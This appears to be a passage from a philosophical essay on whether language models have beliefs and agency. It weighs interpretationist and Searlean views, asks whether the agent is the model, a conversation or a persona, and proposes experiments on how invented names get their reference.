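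We may also discover how the behaviour came about, for example that the model has learned to predict the next word. This explanation makes beliefs unnecessary only if it competes with the explanation in terms of beliefs and is better. Explanations of human actions in terms of neurons do not obviously compete with explanations in terms of beliefs. And "it predicts the next word" is compatible with anything a model might write, so we cannot use it to predict what the model will write. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that the objection is stronger when a model reports conscious experiences, because its training on human reports of such experiences may fully explain its own reports.

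Their default covers only mental states, such as beliefs and desires, that require little of a system according to some plausible theory. They suggest that consciousness, rational deliberation and moral agency may require much more. So we could accept the default and still doubt that a chatbot deliberates about what to do or is responsible for what it does.

Chalmers has suggested the more neutral term *quasi-belief*. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the corresponding belief. Interpretationists will say that quasi-beliefs are beliefs, and Searle's followers will say that they are only as-if beliefs, but both can agree about which quasi-beliefs a model has. One example is the single degree of belief that Smolin and Wilder inferred from a model's answers about a patient. We can use it to predict the model's behaviour without settling what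 belief is.

An agent must also act on its beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein think writing text is a rich enough kind of action for this, since a person who could act only by writing could still have beliefs and desires. They find better evidence in coding agents, models that can edit files and run programs. These systems break a large task into steps, write the code, test it and try something else when a plan fails. We naturally explain this behaviour by what they believe about the code, what they want it to do and what they intend to try next.

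Goldstein and Levinstein also give three reasons for caution. A user sets the agent's goals, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and the agent's training, its instructions and the user's requests may all pull its behaviour in different directions. The first two reasons seem weaker. An employee can act on goals her manager gave her, and a man who forgot everything overnight could still act on what he believed during the day. Developers can give an agent notes from earlier sessions, too. The third matters more to an interpretationist. If small changes in wording kept changing what an agent seemed to want, no single set of desires would predict its behaviour well.

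### Model, conversation or persona

Even if we decide there is an agent, it is not obvious what the agent is. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that questions about representation mainly concern the language model, while questions about action mainly concern the chatbot built on top of it. The chatbot could be a single conversation or a persona, a character that appears in many conversations.

| Candidate | What it is | What its beliefs and goals would help predict | Difficulty |
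|---|---|---|---|
| The model | a fixed set of weights that many users share | knowledge that shows up in every conversation | different conversations may have opposite goals |
| A single conversation | one exchange, including everything written in it so far | what it will say next about Lu or Marion Starlight | it may last only a few minutes |
| A persona | a character with stable habits and values | what different conversations have in common | it can change partway through a conversation |

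Suppose two people use the same model to play chess against each other, one asking it for white's moves and the other for black's. If we treat the model as the agent, we have to say that it wants both sides to win. We can predict the moves better by treating each conversation as a separate player. Similarly, if the model makes up that Lu is at Harvard in one conversation and at Yale in another, it does not help us predict its answers to say that it believes both.

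But some goals seem to last longer than a conversation. Cappelen and Dever distinguish a model's passing goals, such as winning a game, from lasting ones, such as giving users helpful answers. A lasting goal belongs more naturally to the model or its persona than to a single conversation. The persona can also change while the model's weights stay the same, as when Gemini identified itself as Qwen after reading a certain prompt.

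A conversation depends on both the model's weights and its current activations, so we can't divide beliefs neatly between the candidate agents. An interpretationist can accept more than one agent here, just as a committee and its members can each have goals. Anyone who thinks an agent must be conscious will find this harder to accept, because they would have to say which candidate has the experiences.

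Before we can make any de re attribution, we have to choose its subject, such as the model or a single conversation. Unlike the choice of a name for the object, this choice can affect whether the report is true, since a report that is true of one conversation may be false of the model.

### What evidence each side would accept

Researchers could test whether a name that a model invents already stands for a particular person when the model first writes it. They could stop the model just after it writes "Marion Starlight", before it gives any facts about the person, and generate many continuations from that point. If nearly all of them describe Robespierre, the name probably already stood for him, as we would expect when someone introduces a name for a particular person. If one describes Robespierre and another describes Marie Curie, the name did not yet stand for anyone.

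If the continuations agreed, the researchers could look for an internal state that represents Robespierre, change it to represent Marie Curie, and see whether the facts in the continuations changed to match. They could also finish the original text and ask where Marion Starlight was born. A model that connects the name with Robespierre should answer "Arras", which the text does not mention.

For an interpretationist, it would be enough for the continuations to match the correct answers to such questions, as part of a wider pattern. Lederman and Mahowald say radically inconsistent answers about Lu would count against the view, because a model that gave them would have no beliefs about Lu, and a model that did this on every topic would have no beliefs at all. Grzankowski and colleagues would give up an attribution if the behaviour broke down in new cases and the best explanation were that the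 mental state was absent. Cappelen and Dever would also give up a connection, such as the one between action and intention, if the evidence against it were strong enough, but they expect this to take more than a few mistakes, since people make mistakes too.

A bibliotechnist could accept all the results and say that the model has a useful internal record of Robespierre but no intentions. She would then need to explain how the new name gets its reference, either from some person's intentions or without anyone's intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye should be more interested in the change to the internal state, because they define implicit intentions by what leads a speaker to use a word. They would also want to know what makes the state represent Robespierre himself and not just a pattern in the training texts.

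None of this would satisfy someone who agrees with Searle that real thirst involves a conscious feeling. They would want evidence that the system is conscious. Its own reports of being conscious would be weak evidence, because it learned to write such reports from people.
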